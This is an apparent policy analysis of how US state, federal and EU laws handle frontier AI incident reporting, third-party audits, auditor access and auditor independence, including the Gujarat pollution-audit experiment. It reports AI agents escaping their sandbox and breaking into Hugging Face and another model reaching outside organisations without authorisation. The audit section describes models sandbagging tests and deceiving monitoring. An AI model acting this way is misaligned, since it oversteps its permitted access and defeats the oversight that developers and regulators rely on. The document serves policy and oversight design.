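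The remaining possible ground for a report is deception. OpenAI designed the evaluation to test hacking, so the exception for tests of deceptive behaviour might not apply. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw is closer to breaking in than to deceiving someone. The company could also dispute that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could therefore advise in good faith that no report was due. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake.

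If the law applied, and OpenAI had discovered the incident by its announcement on 21 July, its report was due by 5 August. No public document appears to show that OpenAI sent one. That proves little, because California keeps incident reports confidential, and the company may have reported voluntarily.

The answer would be much clearer under the federal bill. If agents leave their sandbox and spend days inside another company's systems, it is hard to say the developer still controls them. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though, so a developer could perhaps argue that it could have switched the agents off at any time.

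The European position is less certain than the table suggests. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and its list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. The code adds them, but it also provides that the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict. A company could therefore argue that a breach without serious harm to people or property needs no report. It could also argue that the prototype was not yet on the market. In any case, the Commission had no enforcement powers yet, and the AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

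The earlier warnings would have been even easier to leave unreported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The messages in May injured nobody, so they fell outside the state definitions. Under the European code, a company is expected to provide data on "near misses" only when they seem connected to a serious incident it is already reporting. An official who had heard about those messages in May could have asked OpenAI about its sandbox two months before the break-in.

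### The developer decides first

A weakness of all these rules is that the developer is the first to judge whether an event must be reported. If its lawyers conclude that it doesn't have to be, the regulator may never find out that there was a question. New York and Illinois reduce the problem slightly, since a company there can't wait until it is certain before reporting. But no reporting trigger helps when the company overlooks the evidence, as OpenAI did with some of its warning signs.

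The state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be fined under those laws for failing to do so.

Employees are the most promising check. California forbids a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

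The whistleblower protections in California's AI law apply to few people. They protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may leave out an engineer who happens to notice something strange in a log. The legislature also dropped contractors from the protections late in the process. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Illinois has a similar rule for covered employees and also lets them report to its emergency agency. The final New York act has no whistleblower section, although the original version banned retaliation, according to the National Law Review.

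The narrow definition of an incident also weakens this protection. If a member of OpenAI's security staff had wanted to tell the Attorney General about the agents' messages in May, they probably could not have pointed to a broken reporting duty. They would have had to rely on a breach of the framework, or on a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and might reasonably have decided to keep quiet.

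Large developers in California and Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and every quarter the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This makes it harder for senior managers to say later that nobody told them, but it does not inform anyone outside the company.

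Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially, through a portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The agency must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Public reporting works best when an outside victim notices the incident, as Hugging Face did. It told the public five days before OpenAI identified itself. When a model deceives the company's monitoring system, there is no such victim to report it.

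### What California's first year has shown

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers reported in SB 53's first year. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries every year from 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

The public reports have produced more evidence so far. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is not a legal finding, but it shows an advantage of public reports, since a small group with no special access could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had published. No outsider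 could do that with the internal-use summaries.

The break-in also changed OpenAI's public position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August it said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The subpoena suggests that whatever OpenAI had sent the state by then did not answer his questions. The Carnegie group, whose authors include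 Ziosi, likewise concluded in its November report on the law that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The risk of too many reports

A broader definition would have covered the July break-in, but it could send officials too many trivial reports. Under the federal bill, an engineer who opens a file of model weights with a colleague's password has arguably caused a critical safety incident. So has an agent that briefly leaves its sandbox and does nothing there. If a developer runs 50,000 agent tests a week and one in 10,000 ends that way, it would have to file five reports a week, or 260 a year, and six such developers would file 1,560. Each day of delay could cost up to $1 million, so cautious lawyers would report nearly everything.

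Too many reports can make the important ones harder to notice. A developer might also look less carefully for problems if everything it found created paperwork and legal risk. The Commission tries to ease concern about legal risk by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that this has yet to be tested in practice.

Even so, getting too few reports is probably worse than getting too many. Officials can sort or ignore a trivial report, but they can't ask about an event they have never heard of. The American forms are short, and better rules could reduce the volume. The European code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report and requires less detail about less serious ones. A legislature could also require immediate reports only when a model reaches systems that its developer doesn't own, or when someone takes the weights out of the company.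 Companies would report everything else as quarterly totals. Under that rule, the July break-in would have required an immediate report, and the messages in May would have been included in a quarterly total.

### Confidential reports

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. California's legislature said such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a report while a flaw remains unfixed. A report on the Artifactory vulnerability, published before anyone had fixed it, would have helped other attackers exploit it. Companies may also write more frankly if rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers can't get the reports through a public-records request.

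Officials can share the reports with one another. In Illinois, incident reports go straight to the Attorney General, who can sue. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) directs the regulator to consider passing them on. California's Office of Emergency Services may, but need not, send them to state agencies, the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the regulator. If an agency receives an alarming report and does nothing, the public may never know, and other developers lose the chance to look for the same flaw in their own systems. The yearly summaries won't help much, because they must be anonymised and very few companies are large enough to matter. Mentioning one loss of control at a large developer could be enough to identify the company, so officials may feel obliged to leave out anything useful.

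Permanent secrecy seems hard to justify. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack peaked, and chose what to include. A state could keep a report confidential until the developer has fixed the flaw, then publish it without the sensitive technical details.

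## What outside auditors may see

Outside auditors can find a breach only if it leaves traces in something the developer lets them see. The late biological tests, for example, would show up in the test records and access logs but not in the model's answers.

### Kinds of access

Evaluators usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access they can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets them inspect its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access is anything in between. For example, an evaluator might see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or retrain the model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights.

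These labels describe access to the model but not to the company. An auditor may also need documents, logs, conversations with staff, unreleased models, and enough time.

| Access to | A breach the auditor would probably miss without it |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | The developer says a filter blocks requests for help with pathogens, but the filter in the released product lets many through. |
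| The model's activations | The framework promises tests of the model's full ability, but the model recognises the tests and deliberately does badly. |
| The model's weights | The developer tests one version, retrains it slightly and releases the result as the tested version. The answers look alike, but the files differ. |
| Documents and logs | Engineers start using a model widely three weeks before its biological tests finish. |
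| Staff | The head of safety signed the release form, as the framework requires, but only because a manager threatened to dismiss anyone who refused. |
| Unreleased and internally used models | The developer uses its strongest model inside the company without assessing the risks. |
| The company over a long period | The developer switches off a monitoring system, and the logging with it, between the auditor's yearly visits. |

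Different kinds of access can reveal some of the same facts. An employee might mention the late tests in an interview, and statistically comparing a model's answers can sometimes show that it isn't the version the developer tested. But a framework is largely a set of promises about what the company will do, so a compliance auditor will usually learn more from logs and staff than from the model's weights. Deep access to the model matters more for judging whether the framework is good enough.

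### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have to take less on the company's word. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
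| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
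| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections of facilities, and several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss the late biological tests, because the auditor would largely rely on the company's written statement that it tests models before wide use. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for release checklists and a sample of logs, and would find the delay if the sample included that model. An AAL-3 auditor would probably notice the engineers starting too early and could object the same week. AAL-4 is meant to catch even a company that has falsified its access logs. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need that level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

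They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. For the companies with the most advanced systems, they want audits to reach AAL-2 soon. That group might include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

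As of December 2025, practice was well below these goals. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or deeper access. Evaluators tested models at a single point in time and rarely looked at how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They describe AAL-1, the minimum level they recommend, as the peak of current practice. A few evaluators have since gained continuing access.

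Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit's findings are accurate for the part examined but misleading about the company. For example, the flagship product may be well guarded while a version built for one large customer has weaker safeguards, or the public interface may be secure while the servers that store the weights are not. The researchers conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole.

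The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they combine kinds of access that don't have to increase together. To check compliance with a framework, an auditor needs the documents and interviews of AAL-2, but perhaps only the model access of AAL-1. AAL-1, the recommended minimum, would therefore be the wrong choice for an Illinois audit, because an auditor at that level can't detect gaps between documents and practice, and finding those gaps is most of the job. Cost is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large under the state laws. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but the conclusion that AAL-1 is not enough follows from what the Illinois auditor has to find out.

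### The legal right to look

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The clause doesn't mention staff, and it is unclear whether a model counts as a "material". Yet the auditor must assess whether the developer has given the senior people responsible for compliance real authority, which is hard to judge from documents alone. An auditor could reasonably insist on interviews, but a reluctant developer could reply that the Act only grants access to materials.

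The developer may forbid the auditor from taking notes or copying, keeping or removing anything, and may require all reading to happen on its premises. These restrictions must protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but the Act doesn't require them to be as light as possible. It also sets no deadline for handing over materials and no procedure for settling a dispute about what is necessary.

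An auditor who is refused information can at least show this in the audit report, which must describe the nature of the information reviewed. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds something without a good reason. Under this approach, if a developer won't show its access logs and has no good reason, the auditor would decline to certify that engineers waited for the tests.

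The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has a stronger access clause for compliance audits. It adds "personnel" and "systems" and requires timely access, though it allows the same security restrictions as Illinois. The IVOs that would assess very large developers get even stronger access rights. Restrictions on their access must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the IVO's report must describe any material limits. An IVO also monitors the company continuously, including its internal use of models. If it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary of Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

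In the EU, the regulator itself has access. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from a provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, alone or with independent experts it appoints, when the documents aren't enough to determine whether the provider complies or when the Office is investigating systemic risk. The Office can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release and can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

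The AI Office sent its first formal requests under Article 91 on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 recipients received them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

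In requests about incidents from the summer, the EU AI Office asked OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

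By early December there was no public sign that the AI Office had begun an Article 92 evaluation, though it could conduct one without announcing it. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that in September a Commission spokesman mentioned the power to evaluate models and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic as questioning.

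Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code doesn't define "sufficient", so for now each developer and evaluator will have to negotiate what it means.

### An Illinois audit report on its way to the state

Suppose an auditor gives a developer a signed report on 1 March 2029. The auditor found that engineers began using a new model widely on 3 June 2028, before the biological tests finished on 24 June, and calls this a material deviation from the framework. The auditor also reports that 400 engineers had access and that the model turned out to be considerably better than its predecessor at planning laboratory work.

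The developer now has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Here it blacks out the name of the model, the number of engineers and the test results. It then sends the redacted report to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General.

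The officials therefore receive the same version that anyone can download from the company's website. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act still allows the same redactions.

The report should still tell them that the company deviated materially from its framework, roughly how, and what the auditor recommends. It also names the people who did the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes their methods. The developer would have trouble justifying removing the finding itself, since a breach of a published promise is hard to call a trade secret. If the developer published a summary claiming full compliance, it would violate the ban on misleading statements.

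But the officials don't learn how capable the model was or how many people used it during those three weeks. Those facts largely determine how serious the breach was, and therefore how large the penalty might be. Without them, the Attorney General would know there are grounds for a lawsuit but couldn't tell whether it is worth bringing.

The officials also cannot easily check the redactions. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, but only someone who has read the redacted text can tell whether the justification is honest. The auditor has read it, but the Act gives the auditor no say in the redactions and allows the developer to impose confidentiality requirements.

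The legislature evidently expected officials to obtain full reports sometimes, because the Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes and working papers from public-records requests when the agency or the Attorney General holds them. The Act doesn't specify how officials would get these documents. A developer might hand them over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might seek them in a lawsuit. At least the report should still exist by then, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

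The federal bill copies much of this procedure for compliance audits, including a provision that gives officials who ask for the report a redacted copy. But another clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, the two clauses seem to give the Under Secretary the full audit report. The drafters should have said so plainly.

The bill's rules for IVO reports are clearer. An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit what the government reads. The Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General can also see the supporting materials on request. The public still gets a redacted version, but officials who think the developer has removed too much can request a review, which the Under Secretary must carry out within 30 days.

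### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access to a frontier model's weights, because giving outsiders access could increase the catastrophic risk that an audit is meant to reduce. The weights are a set of files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each outsider with access is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or whose password it could steal. If five outside teams each had a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one team would lose them would be nearly 5% per year.

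Audits could also expose trade secrets. Staff at an audit firm that works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's training methods to another because they remember what they have read.

Such leaks do happen. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this as an example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. In another of their examples, hackers stole the credentials of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy large amounts of data. Developers also lose secrets when no auditor is involved. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI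 companies.

Developers could protect confidential information by letting auditors inspect it without taking copies away. In company mergers, buyers often study a rival's confidential data in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space. They send a "clean team" whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could likewise read logs on a monitored computer at the developer's office. Model weights can also stay on the developer's machines during an audit. To check whether a developer released the version it tested, an auditor can compute a short digital fingerprint of each version's weights file there and compare the two.

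If the developer supplies the room and computer for an on-site audit, it can watch which records the auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that protect the company's secrets but also stop it from observing or influencing the tests. A ban on note-taking is worse, because an auditor can't reconstruct three weeks of activity from several thousand log entries by memory, and nobody could check the work afterwards. A better rule would let the auditor take full notes and keep them in a locked file on the premises.

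Secure remote access may eventually solve more of this. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip where a program can work on data without letting the people who run the program copy it. An auditor could use one to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Another idea is to use AI auditors whose memory the operators erase after each report.

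Hurel and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for managing these risks. They wrote it for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project, and 39 experts took part, some of them from AI developers and evaluation organisations. The plan's main tool is a matrix that gives a low, medium or high rating to each combination of access type and risk. Types of access include asking the model questions, reading its weights and changing them, and the risks include theft, tampering and stolen passwords.

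Permission to change a model's internals was rated the most dangerous type of access, because an intruder could plant a hidden instruction or remove safeguards. Reading the weights was rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Asking the model questions and seeing test results were rated the least risky overall, but someone who asks enough questions can train an imitation of the model on its answers, and attackers could learn where the model is weak from leaked test results.

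The taskforce matches each risk with precautions and says who is responsible for them. The developer is responsible for the technical ones, such as enclaves or passwords that expire automatically when the evaluation ends. Developers and evaluators share most of the rest, including staff training, contracts on destroying data, and a security check of the evaluator before it gets access. Hurel and colleagues also call for a common vocabulary for levels of access, shared standards for granting and revoking access, and regular revision of the matrix as evidence comes in. The current ratings are expert judgements and only indicative.

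The framework covers evaluators who test models and leaves out government regulators. Its list of access types doesn't include staff interviews, internal messages or records of who used a model and when, all of which a compliance auditor needs. The security objection is weaker against compliance audits because such an auditor seldom needs the most dangerous types of access in the matrix, and the test results the auditor does need are in the group with the lowest overall risk. A stolen list of access dates couldn't be used to build a model, although internal messages can contain trade secrets.

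### When secrecy defeats an audit

Financial auditors read confidential accounts and publish only an opinion, which investors rely on. An AI audit can work the same way if the auditor sees everything relevant and someone with legal power can check the auditor's work. For the late biological tests, the published report could even give both dates without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a terrorist.

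Suppose the auditor instead finds that dozens of contractors can reach the servers that hold the weights, although the framework limits access to ten named employees. Publishing the details before the company fixes the problem would be reckless. An official with the full report could press the company to fix it quickly and check that it had done so. But under the Illinois procedure, the official may see only a blacked-out paragraph and a note that it concerned cybersecurity.

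Secrecy is a harder problem when the dispute is about the quality of a test. Suppose a developer says that its model failed a demanding exercise in laboratory planning. The exercise is kept secret because publishing it could help people with bad intentions and let developers train future models to do well on it, so outside scientists can't judge whether it was demanding. A second auditor could repeat it confidentially, and the federal bill would let the Under Secretary order an assessment for that purpose, but everyone else would still depend on a few people's judgement.

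Illinois could fix the worst part of its problem with a small amendment that gives officials the unredacted audit report on request. The Act already protects such copies from public-records requests. A developer might rightly object that giving a state agency the report creates another place from which secrets can leak. Officials could then read the report at the developer's office, as auditors may have to do with all other material.

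## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditors

An auditor with access to everything can still write a lenient report if its income depends on pleasing the company. It wouldn't have to lie. It could call three weeks of late biological tests a scheduling slip instead of a material deviation, and readers of the report would have trouble proving it wrong. How well an auditor can resist this pressure depends on five things:

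- who selects it;
- who pays it;
- who can dismiss it;
- who controls what it publishes; and
- where its staff worked before and will work next.

An auditor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, a firm that no developer can dismiss may still have many employees who hope to work for a developer soon.

In most audit markets, the audited company selects, pays and can replace its auditor. An auditor that writes a strict report may lose the client, and one known for leniency may gain new ones. Auditors have some reason to be honest, since investors and banks ignore the opinion of a firm they don't trust. But when a company buys an audit only because the law requires one, it may not care whether anyone believes the report.

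### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and reported to the regulator.

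The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

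The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. A comparison group of 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
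- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

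Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

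Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### From factories to AI companies

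Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and there are far fewer frontier AI companies and auditors than there were factories and auditors in Gujarat. Even so, screening AI auditors is probably not enough if the companies they audit can reward lenient ones. Gujarat already had certification, limits on how long an audit firm could keep a client, and the threat of decertification, but a large share of the reports were still false.

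The small number of AI companies makes the problem worse. If six large developers shared three qualified auditors, an auditor with two clients would lose half its audit income by displeasing one of them. A Gujarat team with a full schedule of 15 plants would lose only a fifteenth.

Random assignment would also help less in such a small market. Each developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient auditor, and a conflict of interest might rule out one of the other two. But the main benefit would remain, because the auditor would no longer need the developer's goodwill to get its next assignment.

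A central fund would work as well for six companies as for hundreds. Anthropic proposed something similar in its June 2026 policy framework, which called for government money or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). New York and Illinois already collect fees from large developers to pay for state oversight, and could presumably collect audit fees the same way if their legislatures allowed it.

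Repeating an auditor's work may be easier in AI than it was in Gujarat, at least for compliance audits, because the dates in an access log stay the same unless someone tampers with them, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. With only six audits a year, re-checking 20% of them would mean repeating about one. A state would do better to re-check a random fifth of the findings in every audit.

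An adequacy assessment is harder to re-check, because nobody can measure the true probability of a catastrophe. If a regulator paid assessors for agreeing with one another, it would reward them for repeating the common view.

### Three designs compared

None of the three main American designs takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

| Test | Illinois | California | Federal bill, IVOs |
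|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit; only registered auditors from 2029 | The developer, from among licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Usually the developer; an IVO's fee can't depend on the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules not yet written |
| Who can dismiss? | The developer can hire another firm the next year | The developer; the state can also remove an auditor from the registry or end an IVO's designation | Apparently the developer; the government can also revoke the licence |
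| Who controls publication? | The developer publishes a redacted report | The auditor reports to the developer, with no general duty to publish | The IVO reports to the government and the developer at once; the developer redacts the public copy |
| Where do staff come from and go? | The report must disclose conflicts of interest | A 12-month wait for some former employees of the developer; no wait before joining it afterwards | IVOs must show independence from the AI industry; details not yet written |

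In Illinois, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, for example, but it can still reward a favourable report by hiring the same firm again. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has the same weakness because its compliance audit has the same rules on pay and financial interests.

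### California's registry and designations

California's two laws concentrate on who may call themselves an auditor. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must account for factors including misleading reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. A designated IVO will report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

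CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives 1 January 2029 as the start date for the registry of auditors. After that, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor can't check its own work, so SaferAI, for example, could not conduct a covered audit of the framework it helped G42 write. Auditors must also describe any important gaps in their access. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

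Under the rules, someone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit at the developer must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Team members can't seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but they can apply the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year. Dropping that requirement made auditing more attractive to people who want to work for a developer, which may help with recruitment, but it also gives them a reason to avoid antagonizing the developer they audit.

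Accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This gives the large accounting firms an easy way into the market.

The first Illinois audits come a year before California's registry opens, so the firms that set the early standards for frontier audits may do so without being on any register.

### How a federal verifier could lose its licence

The federal bill goes furthest in supervising the verifiers. To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its metrics, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every part of the plan adequate and can ask expert panels for advice.

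The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan proves materially misleading, if the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if the IVO loses its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if a model the IVO has verified fails to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and the model failed because the developer did not carry out that remedy.

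Suppose an IVO assesses a company whose model weights are poorly protected, and a later inspection finds the risk unacceptable. The IVO would lose its licence if it had called the protection adequate. It would keep its licence if it had warned the company and recommended an adequate fix, which the company ignored. If it had noticed the weakness but recommended an inadequate fix, it would lose its licence, even though the company might have ignored an adequate one too.

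This gives an IVO good reason to write down every weakness it finds. It may write down too many, because a long list of strict recommendations protects its licence. But a developer choosing among IVOs would probably prefer a shorter list. Which pressure is stronger depends on how often the government checks. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments could serve the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat. But the bill sets no minimum number of these assessments, and without them an IVO's mistakes might go unnoticed until a catastrophe.

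Losing its licence is also almost the only penalty an IVO faces. The bill gives IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Even then, victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be liable. Without some protection, a small verifier probably couldn't find insurance against a loss of more than a billion dollars. But the immunity leaves the licensing office almost solely responsible for dealing with careless work.

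### The case for competing verifiers

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the bill's great strength is leaving technical standards out of the statute. The government sets the goal, and private verifiers compete to find the best way to check compliance. When testing methods change, verifiers can revise their plans without waiting for Congress. The idea goes back to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators would compete to meet the government's objectives.

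A market could also attract people whom a government office would struggle to recruit, such as former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans. King expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and expects the threat of losing a license to keep the rest rigorous.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and sponsored SB 813, makes much the same case. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers, so it does not seem to be promoting a market for verification on behalf of prospective buyers.

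The two organisations differ on how much the government should do. King approves of having the Commerce Department set licensing criteria and step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. Fathom is probably right, because a verifier's warning is much less useful if the company can ignore it until the danger is immediate.

### Lenient auditors and fragmented rules

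A developer that avoids slow or expensive verifiers may also avoid strict ones, which often take longer and cost more. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one properly. Federal licences would set a minimum standard, but developers could still look for the most lenient firm that met it.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron fraud came out, as proof that auditors stake their reputations on their work. But the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's false accounts. Its collapse left large companies with fewer auditors to choose from. If only three IVOs held licences, an Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one because that would leave developers with only two to choose from.

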